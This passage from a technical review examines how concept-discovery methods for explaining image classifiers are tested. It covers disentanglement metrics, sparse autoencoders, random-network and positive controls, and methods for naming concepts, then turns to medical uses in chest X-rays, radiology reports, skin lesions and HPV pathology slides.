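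| FourBars | Four grey bars | The brightness of three bars and the height of the fourth |
| ColorBar | One bar | Its colour, width and height in the image |

CLAP also needs class labels, which these datasets lack, so Taeb and colleagues chose a few factors for CLAP to discover and computed yes-or-no labels from them. On Shapes3D they chose the object's size and colour, each with values numbered from 0. The first of four labels is "yes" if the size is at most 5 and the colour is at least 3. On MPI3D they chose shape, size and colour, and one label is "yes" for large objects that are green, red or blue. On SmallNORB they chose the type of object and the lighting. The remaining factors, such as floor colour, don't affect the labels.

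### Scoring recovery

The most common score in these tests is DCI, short for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. Published results often give only the first part, which measures whether each concept stands for a single factor. To compute it, a researcher trains a model to predict each factor from the concept scores and records how much each concept contributed. For one concept, let p₁ to p_K be its importances for the K factors, rescaled to add up to 1. Its score is

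D = 1 + (p₁ log p₁ + … + p_K log p_K) / log K

where 0 log 0 counts as 0. For importances of (0.9, 0.1), using logarithms to base 2, the sum is −0.137 − 0.332 = −0.469 and log 2 is 1, so D is about 0.53.

| Importances | Score |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.53 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) | 0.50 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.61 |

The overall score is a weighted average over the concepts. In Shapes3D, which has six factors, a concept that mixes two of them equally still scores 0.61 (last row) because it excludes the other four.

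*Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the usual scores detect faults deliberately built into representations. DCI's disentanglement score was perfect even when nine of ten factors were missing, because it measures how pure the concepts are, not how many factors they cover. The score fell when the factors were correlated, even if the representation had kept them all.

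Another common score, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), pairs each concept with one factor and averages the correlations. Correlated factors inflate it. Suppose a method returns the mixtures 2z₁ + z₂ and z₁ + 2z₂. If the factors are uncorrelated, MCC is 0.89. If their correlation is 0.9, MCC rises to 0.99, although the method has separated them no better. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, reports MCC together with a uniqueness score, which measures how many dictionary entries each track a different planted feature.

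### CLAP on drawn scenes

Taeb and colleagues report accuracy above 0.99 on all three datasets. They then drew a latent traversal for each variable the classifier used, and judged that each traversal changed a single chosen factor, such as the object's size. The other variables had negligible weights.

The CLAP paper's evidence is rows of pictures that the researchers judged themselves, after choosing CLAP's settings by looking at similar rows. Neither the paper nor its appendices give a DCI, an MCC or any other recovery score. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025), which also looks for hidden class-dependent concepts, uses MCC to score recovery on synthetic data.

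The high accuracy suggests that CLAP's variables are not the reordered, rescaled copies of the factors that its theorem describes. Take three Shapes3D objects with (size, colour) of (0, 2), (6, 8) and (3, 5). Only the third meets the rule for the first label, but it lies halfway between the other two. A linear classifier therefore gives it the average of their scores, which can't be above the cut-off if both of theirs are below. There are enough such trios to keep a linear classifier's accuracy below 0.99 if its inputs are scaled copies of size and colour. CLAP's variables must therefore stretch the factors unevenly, perhaps with a jump between colours 2 and 3, or carry extra information. Uneven stretching would do little harm to a traversal, which could still show one property changing.

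SmallNORB doesn't meet the theorem's conditions either. The theorem requires the variance to differ between labels, but SmallNORB's labels divide the six lighting conditions, numbered 0 to 5, into 0–2 and 3–5. If all six are equally common, both groups have a variance of ⅔. CLAP apparently separated lighting from object type anyway, which is encouraging, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

Taeb and colleagues compared CLAP with Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's self-explaining network and with CCVAE, the model with a block of variables for each label. The self-explaining network's example images for a single concept differed in colour, shape and camera angle. CCVAE's traversals on Shapes3D didn't match the chosen factors. The comparison with the self-explaining network is somewhat uneven, because example images always differ in several ways and the network also has a decoder that could have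 produced traversals.

They also retrained CLAP on MPI3D with parts removed. Judging by the traversals, it needs both the penalty on surplus variables and the autoencoder that sees the label. Recovery also got worse when they gave CLAP only the first of the four labels. They take this as evidence that CLAP needs informative labels, but the test can't separate the effect of missing information from the effect of breaking CLAP's independence assumption, because using one label also makes the factors more dependent. The first label is "yes" for small objects with certain colours and shapes, including white cones, so among the "no" images, small red objects can be cones but small white ones can't. The other labels reduce this dependence, since two of them are based on shape alone.

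### Recovery from an autoencoder's activations

Leemann and colleagues trained and analysed over 300 embedding spaces and scored the results with DCI. They began with FourBars and ColorBar, for which they could write encoders that met their assumptions exactly. On FourBars, each factor changes its own pixels, and the disjoint-mechanisms method recovered the factors perfectly (DCI = 1). The independent-mechanisms method failed, as predicted, because the relative sizes of the factors' effects don't vary between images. On ColorBar, colour, width and height affect overlapping pixels, and only the independent-mechanisms method succeeded. These results confirm the mathematics for encoders written by hand, but real encoders learn their activations from data.

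For a harder test, they trained four kinds of VAE on Shapes3D images in which two factors were correlated. They computed the scores on images without the correlation, so that it wouldn't distort them. These are the results when floor colour and wall colour were correlated:

| | The VAE's own variables | PCA | ICA | Independent mechanisms | Disjoint mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BetaVAE | 0.497 | 0.263 | 0.574 | 0.617 | **0.641** |
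| FactorVAE | 0.507 | 0.358 | 0.294 | 0.551 | **0.584** |
| BetaTCVAE | 0.619 | 0.400 | 0.540 | 0.623 | **0.666** |
| DipVAE | 0.631 | 0.158 | 0.630 | 0.644 | **0.684** |

The largest gain, shown in the first row, was 29% over the VAE's own variables. Across three pairs of correlated factors, one of the two new methods came first in 11 of 12 cases. The exception was FactorVAE with orientation and size correlated, where FactorVAE's own variables scored 0.712 and the better of the two new methods scored 0.595.

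The gains are fairly consistent, but the scores are far from perfect. Even 0.641 is only slightly above the 0.61 that equal mixtures of two factors would get. Leemann and colleagues point out that a perfect score is usually impossible here because the VAEs store some factors nonlinearly. They also note that a small rise in score can make a visible difference. In one example, traversing the VAE's own variables changed floor and wall colour together, while the disjoint-mechanisms method separated them.

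When the factors followed a bell curve, the new methods stayed about 0.145 ahead of BetaVAE up to a correlation of 0.85. Above that, the lead disappeared, possibly because the VAE had merged the two factors.

### Recovery from a trained classifier

The experiment closest to explaining a real classifier gave much weaker results. Leemann and colleagues sorted Shapes3D scenes into eight classes using four binary properties: object colour, wall colour, shape (cylinder or cube) and orientation (left or right). They added some wrong labels near the boundaries and trained an ordinary convolutional network, which reached close to the best possible accuracy. The layer they analysed had six activations, from which they tried to recover the four properties, with and without a correlation between two of the colours.

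| | No correlation | Moderate | Stronger | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single activations | 0.286 | 0.247 | 0.244 | 0.238 |
| PCA | 0.343 | 0.373 | 0.376 | 0.238 |
| ICA | **0.652** | 0.311 | 0.309 | 0.409 |
| Independent mechanisms | 0.266 | 0.333 | 0.302 | 0.295 |
| Disjoint mechanisms | 0.369 | **0.392** | **0.411** | **0.435** |

Without correlation, ICA scored 0.652, roughly what concepts would score if each were 81% one factor and 19% another. Training had grouped the activations into clusters, which suits ICA because ICA needs non-Gaussian factors. With correlation, no method scored above 0.435, which is lower than the 0.50 that concepts would score if each mixed two of the four factors equally. An analyst who gave each concept found with correlation a single name, such as "wall colour", would probably be wrong about many of them.

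The best method also depends on whether the factors are correlated, which an analyst can't measure before knowing what they are. ICA scored clearly highest when the factors were uncorrelated but lost more than half its score when they were moderately correlated. The synthetic task was also easier than explaining a chest X-ray classifier, where there may be 1,024 activations, an unknown number of factors and much subtler signs.

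### Planted concepts and decoys

Tests of other activation-based methods use many more planted concepts, or include some that the classifier should ignore. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used artificial activations instead of images. Each activation was a vector of 100 numbers, made by adding an average of 20 directions drawn from 3,200 planted ones. The autoencoders had the correct dictionary size and number of active entries. Three designs explained 67% to 73% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the planted directions. A Top-K autoencoder recovered nearly all of them when all were equally common, but in practice some features are far rarer than others. These results are strong evidence that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations accurately without recovering the directions that compose them, even when the activations really are sums of a few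 fixed directions.

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, tested whether dictionaries could separate synthetic mixtures of known concepts. Their design, which keeps each dictionary entry at or near a weighted average of real activations, did better than standard sparse autoencoders. This restriction stops entries from pointing in directions far from any image, but an average of real activations can still mix several factors.

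Yeh and colleagues tested ConceptSHAP on drawings of simple shapes, in which only some shapes determined the labels and the rest were decoys. If a method returns a decoy that the classifier ignores, it has found a real factor in the images but explained the classifier wrongly. *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (2026) has a similar dataset with 16 planted patterns, four of them irrelevant to the class, although its method starts from named concepts.

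Planted shortcuts test for the opposite error, missing something the classifier uses. In the Square dataset, from *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026), the task is to judge the brightness of a small square. The background's brightness matches the label in 98% of the training images. Background brightness, like exposure in an X-ray, has no outline for a segmentation method to find.

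### From drawings to photographs and scans

Leemann and colleagues argue that if a method can't recover known factors, there is no reason to rely on it for unknown ones. Passing this test doesn't guarantee that a method will recover unknown factors, though. Success on Shapes3D shows that a method can separate a few conspicuous factors when the images cover their combinations well. An X-ray collection may contain faint signs, rare combinations and factors that are correlated through disease severity.

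Results on photographs are weaker. On the photographed version of MPI3D, no method in Leemann and colleagues' tests scored above 0.383, and the new methods beat the VAE's own latent variables in only 7 of 12 cases. The VAEs' reconstructions blurred the small robot arm and its object, so these variables may have contained little information about either. The same could happen with a small lesion in a scan.

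Leemann and colleagues also looked for 30 concepts in a ResNet-50 trained on photographs of birds. The true factors are unknown, so they matched each concept to the closest of 312 human-annotated attributes, such as white as the primary color. The average rank correlation was 0.559 for disjoint mechanisms, 0.545 for ConceptSHAP, 0.527 for ACE and 0.390 for ICA. Disjoint mechanisms, the method with a guarantee, had only a small lead over ConceptSHAP, which has none. With 312 attributes to choose from, even a meaningless direction will match one fairly well, and ICA was not much better than random directions.

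Photographs with a known shortcut are a useful intermediate test. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) looked for shortcuts in five such datasets, including Waterbirds, where the background of land or water usually predicts the type of bird. Its method examines images that are hard for the classifier and proposes words for what they have in common. The researchers set a target in advance of confirming the true shortcut in at least four datasets, with at least half of the confirmed proposals correct. They missed this target under their strict rule and met it under a lenient rule in one run. One component never named gender as a shortcut in photographs of celebrities because its instructions excluded the identity of the object.

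*ICON decomposition* (2026) also describes a shortcut planted in medical images. Ten networks were trained on photographs of skin lesions, with the outline of a microscope lens added at rates from 0% to 90%. The researchers measured how much of each network's accuracy depended on the lens. Their method gave the lens more importance as this reliance rose, while linear probes and two kinds of concept vector showed only subtle and inconsistent differences between a clean network and one that used the shortcut. All these methods had the lens on their list of concepts from the start, whereas a discovery method would have the harder task of finding it unprompted.

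## How can one check a discovered concept and the name given to it?

A method that recovers factors planted in drawings may still return a concept that a real classifier ignores, or one that the classifier relies on but that matches nothing a person could name. An analyst who finds a concept that looks like "tube in the chest" therefore needs to check both that the classifier uses the concept and that the concept responds to tubes.

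### Removing concepts and adding them back

To test the first claim, the analyst can change the activations and see how the score changes. If a method rebuilds an image's activations as u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + u₃v₃, she can delete concept 1 by setting u₁ to zero, then pass the result through the head to get the new score. This measures the effect of removing the whole concept, rather than the effect of a tiny step along a concept's direction, as TCAV does.

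A deletion test removes the concepts one after another, starting with the one that the method ranks highest. Suppose three concepts contribute 4, 2 and 1 to a class score of 7:

| Concepts removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Average height of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution first | 7 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Smallest contribution first | 7 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 4.5 |

The faster the score falls, the better the ranking. An insertion test starts with no concepts and adds them in the same order, which here gives scores of 0, 4, 6 and 7.

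Deleting a concept and restoring only that concept provide the same information when the concepts' contributions to the score add up, but the two tests can give different results when concepts overlap. For example, if a classifier recognises a police van by either its logo or its siren, deleting the logo leaves the score unchanged, yet the logo alone is enough to restore the score.

Deletion also moves the activations away from those that occurred in training, which can lower the score by itself. The analyst should therefore delete random directions of the same size for comparison. If deleting the "tube" concept lowers accuracy by 30 percentage points and deleting a random direction lowers it by 25, the tube result is weak evidence that the classifier relies on that concept.

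A deletion test can also miss the activations that a classifier's prediction depends on. Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, ran a deletion test on a vision transformer, rebuilding the activations of the image patches from concepts. The rebuilt activations preserved 98% of the predictions, but deleting the concepts had almost no effect (a score of 0.02, where higher is better). The classification head computes its prediction from a separate summary vector, which the researchers had left intact. This may also explain why so many predictions survived the rebuilding.

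None of these tests checks a name. If someone swapped the labels "tube" and "enlarged heart", every curve would stay the same.

### Scores from untrained networks

Adebayo and colleagues tested heatmaps on networks with random weights, and the same control works for concepts. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied it to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and made copies with random weights.

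For a sample of dictionary entries from each autoencoder, a second language model wrote an explanation of each entry based on texts that activated it. It then used the explanation to judge whether highlighted tokens (words or parts of words) had activated the entry. For the largest model, the scores from trained and random networks overlapped. The scores fell to about chance only when the trained network received fresh noise in place of each token.

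A simple calculation suggests why a random network can do so well. Suppose the input is a sum of a few factors, x = Dz, where most entries of z are zero. A layer with random weights W turns it into

Wx = (WD)z

The factors and their amounts stay the same, and only their directions change. An autoencoder could find them even though the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks may increase this kind of structure, but leave open which effect explains their results.

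Even an untrained image network would probably preserve differences in brightness in its activations. An autoencoder trained on those activations might then learn a concept for "dark background". This concept would match a real factor in the images without showing that the classifier had learned to use it during training.

Heap and colleagues did, however, see a wider gap between trained and random networks in their smaller models. They also cite work by Bricken and colleagues in which such scores separated trained one-layer models from random ones, and work by Karvonen and colleagues in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models. In random networks, the entries tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, whereas in trained networks the later layers had less token-specific entries. So the autoencoders probably do find something the networks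 learned in training, but the average explanation score doesn't capture it. Heap and colleagues claim no more than this. Their results also concern language, so anyone using an autoencoder on an image classifier should run the control on a random copy of that classifier.

### Classifiers with a known answer

A positive control is a network that an analyst has trained to detect one known feature. If an audit of this network misses that feature, the analyst has little reason to trust the audit on other networks.

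Rahman and colleagues built such controls for their audit of melanoma classifiers. They moved the diffusion model's setting for one of the seven checklist features from 0 to 1, held the other six fixed, and recorded the change in the classifier's logit (its score before conversion to a probability). They did this from four starting points: the feature values of real benign lesions, those of real melanomas, and an artificial typical case of each.

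The researchers wrote eight rules into their code, each before the run that tested it:

| Rule | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | In each of two positive controls, the right feature has the largest positive and significant effect from at least 3 of 4 starting points. A network trained on shuffled labels responds less than a quarter as strongly as the melanoma classifiers. | Failed. Pigmentation passed from 4 starting points and bluish-white veil from none. The shuffled-label network met its condition. |
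| 2 and 3 | New, matched controls pass the same test for the right feature. A feature counts as valid if at least 3 of its 4 controls pass. | All 16 controls passed, for four features. |
| 4 | The same, with control labels from a second network. | All 12 controls passed, for three features. The fourth had too few images. |
| 5 | The average effect in six melanoma classifiers exceeds the 95th percentile of 18 shuffled-label networks. | Clearest for pigmentation (1.01 against 0.88) and regression, meaning faded or scar-like areas (0.78 against 0.43). |
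| 6 | The pigmentation effect is reliably positive in at least 12 of 15 melanoma classifiers, and the largest on average. | Positive in 15 of 15, with an average rise of 3.12. |
| 7 | The same in at least 5 of 6 classifiers trained on another collection. | Positive in 6 of 6, with an average rise of 4.01. |
| 8 | Compare the network that measures the features with experts' labels on 200 images (no pass mark). | AUC from 0.58 to 0.92, depending on the feature. |

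The first rule failed because the control was badly designed. Veil is so rare that its estimated value reached 0.5 in only 41 of 33,126 images. The researchers had trained the control to separate the quarter of images with the highest veil values from the quarter with the lowest, but these groups differed by only 0.33 standard deviations in veil and by 1.22 in blood vessels. In the audit, the vessel and pigmentation settings each raised the network's score by 4.9, while the veil setting raised it by 1.2. The audit may well have described the network correctly. TCAV passed this control, but only because its example images came from the same misleading labels.

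The researchers trained the matched controls for the four features whose settings worked best, using pairs of images with the same diagnosis and similar values for the other six features. The two groups of images for each control differed by at least 2.14 standard deviations in the target feature and by at most 0.158 in any other. The labels came from the same network that had labelled the generator's training images, so an error shared by both sets of labels could have made a control and a setting agree. Rule 4 reduces this risk, although the second network had learned from the same expert-labelled images as the first.

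The shuffled-label networks exposed weaknesses in the rules themselves. The one in rule 1 passed largely because its scores hardly varied for any image. After adjusting for this, its response was 0.47 times that of the melanoma classifiers, well above the limit of 0.25. Rule 2 would also have accepted 4 of the 18 shuffled-label networks as pigmentation detectors. Rahman and colleagues therefore propose a stricter measure:

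margin = (effect of the right feature − largest other effect) / spread of the network's scores

If the right feature raises the score by 6, the next one raises it by 4, and the scores have a standard deviation of 2, the margin is 1. All 16 controls for pigment network (a mesh of brown lines) and blood vessels, with either set of labels, had larger margins than any shuffled-label network, as did 7 of the 8 for pigmentation. The regression controls had margins between −0.06 and 0.04, so their four passes are weak evidence. The regression effect also mostly disappeared in classifiers trained on the other collection.

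A method can pass good positive controls and still be wrong about the classifier of interest. The researchers tried a second method, which predicts a classifier's score from the measured features of real photographs, and it also found the right feature in all 16 matched controls. In all six melanoma classifiers, however, it ranked blood vessels first, while the edited images gave an average rise in score of 2.77 for pigmentation and only 0.29 for vessels. The disagreement seems to arise partly because the vessel setting also weakens other features, which lowers the score and hides the response to vessels. Matching also removes most of the correlation between features, so the controls don't test how the second method handles correlated features in ordinary data.

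We also know only what a positive control was trained to detect, not how it detects it. A network trained to detect blood vessels might do so by measuring redness. No dermatologist has checked the edited images. A separate detector confirmed that the pigment network setting adds a pigment network, but not that it adds the atypical kind that doctors look for. The neural network used to measure the features was barely better than chance at telling typical from atypical pigment networks (AUC 0.58).

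The audit gives fairly strong evidence that these classifiers respond to the pigmentation edit, but weaker evidence that they respond to what a dermatologist would call irregular pigmentation, because the edit also changes colour and other features.

### From a concept to a name

A person can name a concept after looking at examples or a latent traversal, but people often choose different words, as they did for ACE's clusters. An image-text model can instead compare the concept's images with a list of phrases and pick the best match. A language model that accepts images can also write a description, as GPT-4.1 did for De Santis and colleagues.

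Zhang and colleagues distinguish finding a unit that matches a given name from naming a given unit. Their example is a dictionary entry that is active on every tiger but also on cars. Someone searching for "tiger" might select this entry because it misses no tigers. But "tiger" would be the wrong name for it, and an analyst who looked only at its strongest examples might never see a car. An entry's images may also form a group for which no word exists. An automatic system that always returns its best phrase hides this, so it should be able to report that no phrase fits.

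### Starting from a list of names

Akash and colleagues reverse the usual order in language-anchored decomposition (LAD). CRAFT and similar methods factorise the activations as A ≈ UV, learn both tables and leave the naming for later. LAD fills in U from a list of names and learns only V:

1. For each class, GPT-4o-mini lists 25 visual phrases, such as "pointy ears" for a cat. A filter removes the class name and phrases that mean nearly the same thing.
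2. The program draws a small red circle at one position in an image, and the image-text model CLIP scores how well the result matches each phrase. Repeating this over a grid gives a map for every phrase, and these maps form U.
3. The method finds the non-negative V that best rebuilds the classifier's activations.
4. For a new image, it keeps V fixed and estimates the amounts from the activations, without using CLIP.

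The researchers compared LAD with the unnamed methods on everyday photographs, retinal photographs and skin lesions, with 25 concepts per class. Higher is better throughout:

| | Everyday photographs: insertion | Everyday photographs: deletion | Retina: deletion | Skin: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAD | 0.973 | 0.902 | 0.954 | 0.418 |
| FACE | 0.952 | 0.939 | 0.863 | 0.254 |
| CRAFT | 0.918 | 0.808 | 0.850 | 0.366 |
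| ICE | 0.907 | 0.545 | 0.455 | not reported |

When the researchers let the method learn U instead of taking it from CLIP, its deletion score on everyday photographs fell from 0.902 to 0.507. They conclude that language helps the method find directions the classifier relies on. Language clearly changes the result, but FACE scored 0.939 without any, and the comparison doesn't show that the phrases are the right ones. A better test would be to attach the maps to the wrong phrases, or use random maps that are equally smooth, and check whether the score falls.

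LAD also reports a percentage for each concept in an image, such as "pointy ears". This percentage is the concept's share of the rebuilt activations, not of the class score. A concept could have a large percentage and no effect on the prediction if the head does not use those activations.

The list of names limits LAD in the same way as a known-concept probe. Suppose a classifier detects pneumonia only from a marker in the corner of the film, and the list contains just "dense area". Take two patches and two activations, one for dense tissue and one for the marker:

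| | Activations | CLIP's score for "dense area" |
|---|---|---|
| Lung patch | (1, 0) | 0.3 |
| Corner patch | (0, 1) | 0.1 |

The direction that best rebuilds these activations is (3, 1), so "dense area" now includes some of the marker. The estimated amounts are 0.3 in the lung and 0.1 in the corner, and the heatmap is brightest over the lung. The rebuilt marker activations add up to 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, and deleting "dense area" reduces both this total and the pneumonia score to zero. The concept has a sensible name and heatmap and a perfect deletion result, yet the classifier ignores dense tissue. With 25 phrases, the reconstruction would be closer, but the marker would still be misnamed or left out.

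Akash and colleagues report cases where names were attached to the wrong image regions. On skin lesions, phrases such as "irregular shape" mostly marked the lesion's border or the surrounding skin and left the patterns inside the lesion unexplained. This probably accounts for the low deletion scores, since removing the border concepts left the classifier's main evidence in place. With the vision transformer, "large ears" covered an elephant's whole head, and "cold blooded" marked the rocks and water around a crocodile. "Cold blooded" isn't a visible property, although the prompt had asked for visible ones.

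### Letting a model propose its own phrases

Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *S²COPE*, do without a fixed list. A vision-language model writes several descriptions of each image, and CLIP scores how well each one picks out its own image from a batch. For description c of image x, the score is

R = log(e^{s(c, x)/τ} / sum of e^{s(c, x′)/τ} over all images x′ in the batch)

where s is CLIP's similarity and τ is a constant. Suppose that in a batch of three images, a specific description gets an exponential of 8 for its own image and 1 for each of the others. Its score is log(8/10) ≈ −0.22. A generic description that gets 8 for all three scores log(1/3) ≈ −1.10. Training makes the model more likely to write the kind of description that scores higher.

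After ten rounds on unlabelled nature photographs, the researchers collected the phrases into a bank and trained a linear classifier on each image's similarity to them. Across eight collections, its accuracy was on average 7.37 percentage points higher than that of the best of four earlier methods. On skin lesions it reached 79.3%, against 71.0%. Ten volunteers compared descriptions of 39 images and preferred the trained model's to the untrained model's 96% of the time. High accuracy is weak evidence that the names fit, since earlier bottlenecks did well with many random concepts. The volunteers' judgement is better evidence, but only of how well the phrases describe the images, not of how any classifier makes its decisions.

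A test on skin photographs comes closer to that. Coloured calibration patches appear beside many benign lesions in this collection, and the model produced phrases such as "orange circular marker" without anyone mentioning patches. The researchers then inserted patches into photographs of malignant lesions that a linear classifier had recognised. The classifier got 74.9% of them wrong, so it was relying on the patches. When they retrained it without the images that the patch phrases had flagged, it got 59.9% wrong.

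The phrases therefore described a real shortcut, although removing the flagged images fixed only a small part of the problem. Xiang and colleagues also used labels showing which images had patches to choose which phrases to filter on. A developer who didn't already suspect the patches would have to pick those phrases out of the whole bank. The method can also propose only concepts that the vision-language model can describe and CLIP can recognise.

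### Testing whether a name fits

One can test a name directly by hiding what it refers to. Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptSMILE*, do this for three concepts in retinal photographs: lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. They divide each photograph into small regions, hide different combinations of them, and record how much each concept's score changes. They then train a simpler model to predict these changes from which regions were hidden.

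The audit has five measures:

- **Attribution accuracy:** whether the regions that affect "blood vessels" contain blood vessels.
- **Fidelity:** how well the simpler model predicts the changes.
- **Faithfulness:** the correlation between how much of the relevant evidence is hidden and how much the score changes.
- **Stability:** whether the important regions stay the same after someone adds a date or a logo. If they were {1, 2, 3} before and {2, 3, 4} after, two of the four regions are in both sets, and the stability is 0.5.
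- **Consistency:** how little the results vary when the audit repeats on the same image.

Mollapour and colleagues compared concepts from MedSAM, a medical segmentation model, with answers from a vision-language model. MedSAM's concepts matched the right regions better and had higher fidelity, with the simpler model explaining 85% of the variation. The vision-language model was more faithful for blood vessels and more stable under some of the added marks.

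High fidelity alone is not evidence that a concept's name is correct. If a score called "blood vessels" responded only to a date stamp, the simpler model could still predict that score almost perfectly. Attribution accuracy and faithfulness would expose the error, but they require someone to mark where the vessels are, and nobody can do that for a concept that has no name yet. The study also didn't include a diagnostic classifier. Its audit can show that "blood vessels" responds to blood vessels, but a hospital would still need a deletion test or edited images to find out whether its own classifier uses them.

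## What has concept discovery found in medical images?

Mollapour and colleagues chose their concepts in advance, but in most medical applications of concept discovery, doctors interpret the concepts after the method has found them. A concept may turn out to be a known sign of disease, a shortcut, or a possible new sign that still needs confirming.

Some studies analyse a classifier that makes a diagnosis, while others analyse a general-purpose model. Studying a general-purpose model can reveal patterns in medical images, but not how any particular classifier reaches its decision.

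### Heart shape and lung shape

CLAP provides the weakest evidence. On chest X-rays with 14 disease labels each, Taeb and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.903 for CLAP and 0.898 for CCVAE, the model with a block of variables for each label. CLAP's traversals changed the outlines of the heart and the lungs separately. In the two CCVAE traversals the researchers show, the heart and lungs changed together, so neither variable has an obvious name.

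Neither accuracy shows that the model can detect disease. Most patients don't have most of the 14 diseases. A program that always answered "absent" would be more accurate than CLAP if fewer than 9.7% of the correct answers were "present", and more accurate than CCVAE if fewer than 10.2% were. If diseases were present 5% of the time on average, its accuracy would be 0.95. AUC would have been a better measure, because a program that gives every film the same score gets an AUC of 0.5 however rare the disease is.

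There is also little evidence for the concept names. The acknowledgements thank one person, Pietro Spolettini, for help in interpreting the X-rays. The main comparison shows only the two ends of each traversal and highlights the changes, which makes it easy to agree with the label. Taeb and colleagues describe the changes as "very nuanced" and consider this natural because real signs are subtler than those in synthetic pictures. But people can also read too much into a subtle change. A stronger test would be to show several radiologists the traversals without labels and check whether they independently choose the same names.

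The "lung shape" variable has a larger weight for infiltration than for atelectasis, which the researchers consider natural. But the dense material of infiltration should mainly change how white the lung looks, whereas the partial collapse of atelectasis seems more likely to change its shape. The variable may therefore also encode the brightness of the tissue. If a traversal showed both changes, people could easily name the variable after the more visible one.

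CLAP is itself the classifier that it explains. It recovered two properties that radiologists already look at, and the chest X-ray experiment revealed no shortcut and led to no new hypothesis.

### A model that writes radiology reports

Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, looked for concepts in MAIRA-2, a model that writes the findings section of chest X-ray reports. The concepts therefore concern report writing rather than diagnosis by a classifier. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 dictionary entries on activations from the model's middle layer. GPT-4o described nearly every entry from 50 examples, and a language model then used each description to predict which of 200 other examples activated the entry.

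They scored these predictions with F1, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5. Only 288 entries (1.8%) scored above 0.75, and 7,500 (46%) scored below 0.5. Entries for the placement or removal of a chest tube (0.96) and for a twisted or calcified aorta (0.89) were among the best. An entry for the use of "however" in the findings scored 0.93, so a high score doesn't mean a concept is medical. Some entries were duplicates, including two for atelectasis that scored well.

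The researchers gave GPT-4o only text because they doubted that it could read X-rays reliably. MAIRA-2 can take a patient's previous report as input as well as images, so an entry described as "chest tube placement" might respond to the words "chest tube" in that report rather than to a tube in the image. Heap and colleagues' results also call for caution, because explanation scores in their largest language model were about as high with random weights as with trained ones.

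Bouzid and colleagues also tested whether the entries affect what MAIRA-2 writes. They added an entry's direction to the activations to make the model mention the concept, or subtracted it to suppress the concept. A language model compared the reports written with and without the change. Some reports changed only as intended, some also changed in other ways, and others changed only in unintended ways or not at all. The researchers call this "mixed success", although they had chosen entries with good descriptions. Evidently, a description can predict when an entry is active even if it doesn't predict how adding or subtracting the entry's direction will change the report.

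Others have applied sparse autoencoders directly to medical image encoders. Bouzid and colleagues cite Le and colleagues, who found several recognisable tissue concepts in a pathology model, and Abdulaal and colleagues, who composed reports from descriptions of a chest X-ray encoder's entries.

### Tissue patterns in cancer slides

*CLEAR-HPV* (Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues, 2026) explains a trained classifier through discovered concepts and measures how much of its performance the concepts retain. The classifier, CLAM, predicts from a microscope slide whether a head or neck tumour is associated with human papillomavirus (HPV). HPV status affects prognosis and treatment, but pathologists can't determine it reliably from a routine slide, so they order a laboratory test.

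A slide is too large to process at once, so CLAM works on small tiles. A pretrained encoder turns each tile into a list of features, which CLAM converts into its own activations. CLAM gives each tile an attention weight and combines the tiles into one prediction. CLEAR-HPV groups the tiles' activations into ten clusters, optionally after multiplying each tile's activations by its attention weight. It then describes each slide with ten numbers, the share of the slide's tiles in each cluster. A simple rule predicts HPV status from these numbers.

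These are the average results on 106 slides from 102 patients:

| | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| CLAM | 0.765 | 0.863 |
| Ten concepts, with attention weights | 0.784 | 0.843 |
| Ten concepts, without attention weights | 0.749 | 0.889 |
| Ten clusters of the encoder's features | 0.709 | 0.847 |
| Tiles grouped by attention alone | 0.538 | 0.674 |

Ten numbers preserve most of the information CLAM needs, much more than the attention map alone does. For comparison, labelling all 102 patients HPV-negative would be correct for 64 of them.

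The fourth row makes it less clear that the concepts explain CLAM. Its clusters come from the encoder's features, before CLAM processes them, yet their AUC is practically the same as that of the attention-weighted concepts. With so few slides, the results also varied a lot between test runs. Tissue patterns that predict HPV are apparently easy to find in these images, whether or not CLAM relies on them. However, Qin and colleagues report that the encoder's clusters mix tissue from HPV-positive and HPV-negative tumours more than CLEAR-HPV's do, which suggests that CLAM's activations add something.

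They also compute a "recovery score" that measures how close the rule's accuracy, AUC and other performance figures are to CLAM's. This score can't establish that the rule is faithful to CLAM, because it doesn't compare their predictions slide by slide. CLAM and the rule could each misclassify 20 of 100 slides, and so have the same accuracy, without getting any of the same slides wrong. The researchers could test faithfulness by counting the slides on which the two agree, or by removing one cluster's tiles and checking whether CLAM's prediction changes.

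The concepts include keratinizing tissue (which produces keratin, the protein in skin and hair), basaloid tissue (small, dark, closely packed cells) and stroma (the supporting tissue around a tumour). Pathologists already know that HPV-negative tumours more often show keratinizing tissue and that HPV-positive ones are often basaloid. CLEAR-HPV therefore recovered known signs, which gives some reassurance about CLAM but offers pathologists nothing new.

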